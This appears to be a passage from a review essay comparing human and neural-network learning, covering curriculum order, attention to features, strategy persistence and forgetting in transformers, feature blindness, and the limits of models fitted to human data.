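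Rubruck and colleagues could not measure people's internal representations, so they used reaction times. Someone who considers only the rule's feature should answer as quickly for exceptions as for other bugs. With the mixed order, reaction times did not differ reliably in the first two blocks, but by the fourth, people took about 11% longer on exceptions, apparently because they had begun to treat these bugs differently.

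A second measure used the one-feature task. People tend to slow down when a feature they are attending to changes from one trial to the next. For each feature, Rubruck and colleagues therefore calculated

average time when the feature changed / average time when it stayed the same

and compared this ratio with the average for all three features. The relevant feature's ratio rose during training relative to the others. People who had focused on it most by the end also gained more from the simple-to-complex order later (p = 0.015).

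These results show that narrower attention goes with a larger benefit, as the network account predicts. But they do not show compression inside the brain, because the wings, antennae and body pattern are in different parts of the picture, and a person whose answers do not slow when the antennae change may not have looked at them. Researchers could check this with an eye tracker.

Rubruck and colleagues cite brain-imaging work on a closely related task, in which activity in the prefrontal cortex had more dimensions when the task was more complex. This finding makes compression in people more plausible but does not show that compression slows later learning. They also cite a study in which adults benefited from seeing exceptions late but children did not, which fits the evidence that young children attend more broadly than adults.

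### Keeping an old strategy while learning a new one

In the first bug experiment, the simple-to-complex order lowered the networks' accuracy on bugs that followed the rule by 2.4 points compared with the mixed order, whereas people's accuracy on these bugs improved. The networks had partly forgotten the rule, but the extra mixed block was enough to restore their accuracy.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, found a larger difference between people and small transformers. Each trial showed an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven number labels. During training, the ring contained a copy of the central image, and the right label was always three steps clockwise from that copy. A learner could memorise the label for each image or discover the three-step rule. Tests with new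 images required the rule, while tests with familiar images and an unhelpful ring required memory.

The variety of training images had much the same effect on people and transformers. People who trained on many equally common images scored 86% with new images and 7% from memory, where guessing would give 10%. Those who mostly saw a few repeated images scored 17% with new images and 97% from memory. The transformers showed the same tradeoff and switched from the rule to memory at about the same level of repetition. With a suitable mixture of common and rare images, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies.

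The order of training affected people differently. One group of 50 people saw varied images first and repeated ones later, and another group saw the reverse. Those who started with varied images were better at using the rule and just as good at remembering labels. Those who started with repeated images had trouble finding the rule later, even though memorised labels were of little use with the varied images. This resembles the persistence of a feature, except that a strategy persisted instead.

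The transformers adapted to the second half of training in either order, but lost the first strategy as they learned the second. When the task changed, they were therefore more likely to forget a useful strategy than to keep using a useless one.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also compared how the two learners applied the rule. They blurred the screen and had people uncover parts of it with a mouse. People who had trained on varied images usually found the copy of the central image and then moved to the label three steps away. In the transformer, one attention head first linked every image in the ring to its label, and a second head then found the label linked to the central image. Both learners therefore matched an image and linked it to a label, but the transformer linked all the images to their labels before searching for the match.

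Transformers can sometimes benefit from ordered training. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on examples in the prompt. When 90% of the early training examples came from one task and the mixture gradually became equal, all 100 networks learned to handle new strings. With an equal mixture throughout, only 22 did. The early task stayed in the training data to the end, whereas Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield removed the first kind of example halfway through. This may be why their transformers lost the earlier skill and those of Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues kept it.

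People also forget when a new task interferes with an old one. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues taught people and networks one task, then another, then retested them on the first. When the tasks were similar, both benefited more from what they already knew but had more difficulty returning to the first task. People and networks therefore differ in degree in how well they keep old knowledge, and the difference depends on the task.

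### When instructions help

People can sometimes start using a feature they had ignored after someone tells them about it. Löwe and colleagues explained the colour rule to all participants before the last block of the dots experiment, to check that those who had not discovered it could still use it. Their networks cannot be given such an explanation. An experimenter could open the colour gate by hand, but if noise had given the colour weight the wrong sign, the network would give the wrong response.

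But instructions do not always help people. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and image networks to sort figures into five categories. Each figure was made of small coloured patches arranged in five bars. Both the overall shape and a second feature predicted the category, but in some experiments shape was informative in only 80% of the training pictures and the second feature in all of them. Each experiment had 25 human participants.

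People still relied on shape when the second feature was the position of one coloured patch, the colour of one bar or the average size of the patches. In a test with the shape removed, their accuracy was between 18% and 24%, where guessing would give 20%. The networks relied almost entirely on the more predictive feature. People did better when the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, which 18 of the 25 participants used.

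Malhotra and colleagues tried to make a network more like a person by training it on pictures that encourage reliance on shape. They then froze every layer except the last and trained the network on the figures. It still preferred the second feature whenever that feature was more predictive.

A preference for shape does not fully explain the human results. In another experiment, the figures had no consistent shape, so the other feature was the only useful one:

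| Useful feature | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 99% |
| Average size of the patches | 52% |
| Colour of one bar | 21% |
| Position of one coloured patch | 17% |

The networks learned all four features. Malhotra and colleagues then left out the easy whole-figure colour and ran the task with new participants, who were told which feature mattered, shown examples and given more time to view each figure. People still performed at chance with the bar and the patch, although a pilot study had confirmed that people could see and locate a single patch.

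The most likely explanation is limited memory. To learn which bar colour goes with a category, a person might have to remember all five colours and compare them with those in earlier figures. A network can store such relations in its weights over many passes through the data. People can therefore neglect a predictive feature for a reason that has little to do with learned inattention, compression or small weights.

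The comparison favours the networks in one respect, because they trained on 2,000 pictures until they stopped improving, whereas people had 300 to 500 training trials. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that some people might learn to use patch size with much more practice. The results are also consistent with people and networks sharing a mechanism when the features are simple. The colour of the dots resembles the colour of a whole figure, which people learned easily when it was the only useful feature.

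### Fitted results and new predictions

These networks may resemble people because researchers designed them to. Löwe and colleagues gave their network a gate for each feature, chose a penalty that could hold the gates closed, and picked a learning rate that matched people's average speed. They also tried networks with an internal layer of 48 units and gates on the input connections, but only 18 of 99 also switched abruptly. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can produce this behaviour under certain conditions, but not that people's brains meet those conditions.

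The objection also applies to the bug experiments, but less strongly. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise and chose the one that best matched people's learning curves. They also treated 30% of the network's answers as random guesses and chose small starting weights, which encourage compression. But the simple-to-complex order improved accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations, so that benefit did not depend on careful fitting.

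The second bug experiment is the best reply to the concern that the model was chosen to fit the data. Rubruck and colleagues kept every setting from the first experiment and estimated only how often the networks should guess in each phase. These guess rates could not by themselves produce the larger benefit after one-feature training, yet both the networks and people showed it. This is more persuasive than a close match to data already used to choose the model.

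The result in people is statistically modest, however, with a p-value of 0.02 for the difference in benefit between the two earlier tasks in the final test. The data came from five sessions, and the researchers changed the attention checks, feedback times and pay before the last two. It would help to repeat the experiment with preregistration and to compare the results with ALCOVE, which might predict the same result for a different reason.

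A harder test of the gated network would make movement random just as colour begins to predict the answer. The average push on the colour gate would then be as strong as with an error of 1, so the gate should open once the colour weight exceeds about 0.32. More networks should switch to colour than when movement still predicts the answer. Networks with smaller colour weights should stop relying on movement and guess until noise makes the weight large enough.

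People might behave differently because failure can prompt them to search for another rule. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* describes rapid changes in animals' behaviour and brain activity when an old strategy stops working and they start to explore. In the gated network, the noise stays the same however often the network fails. Evidence that many people nevertheless stopped using movement and then guessed for a long time, with the colour visible, would support the model much more strongly than similar numbers of switches.
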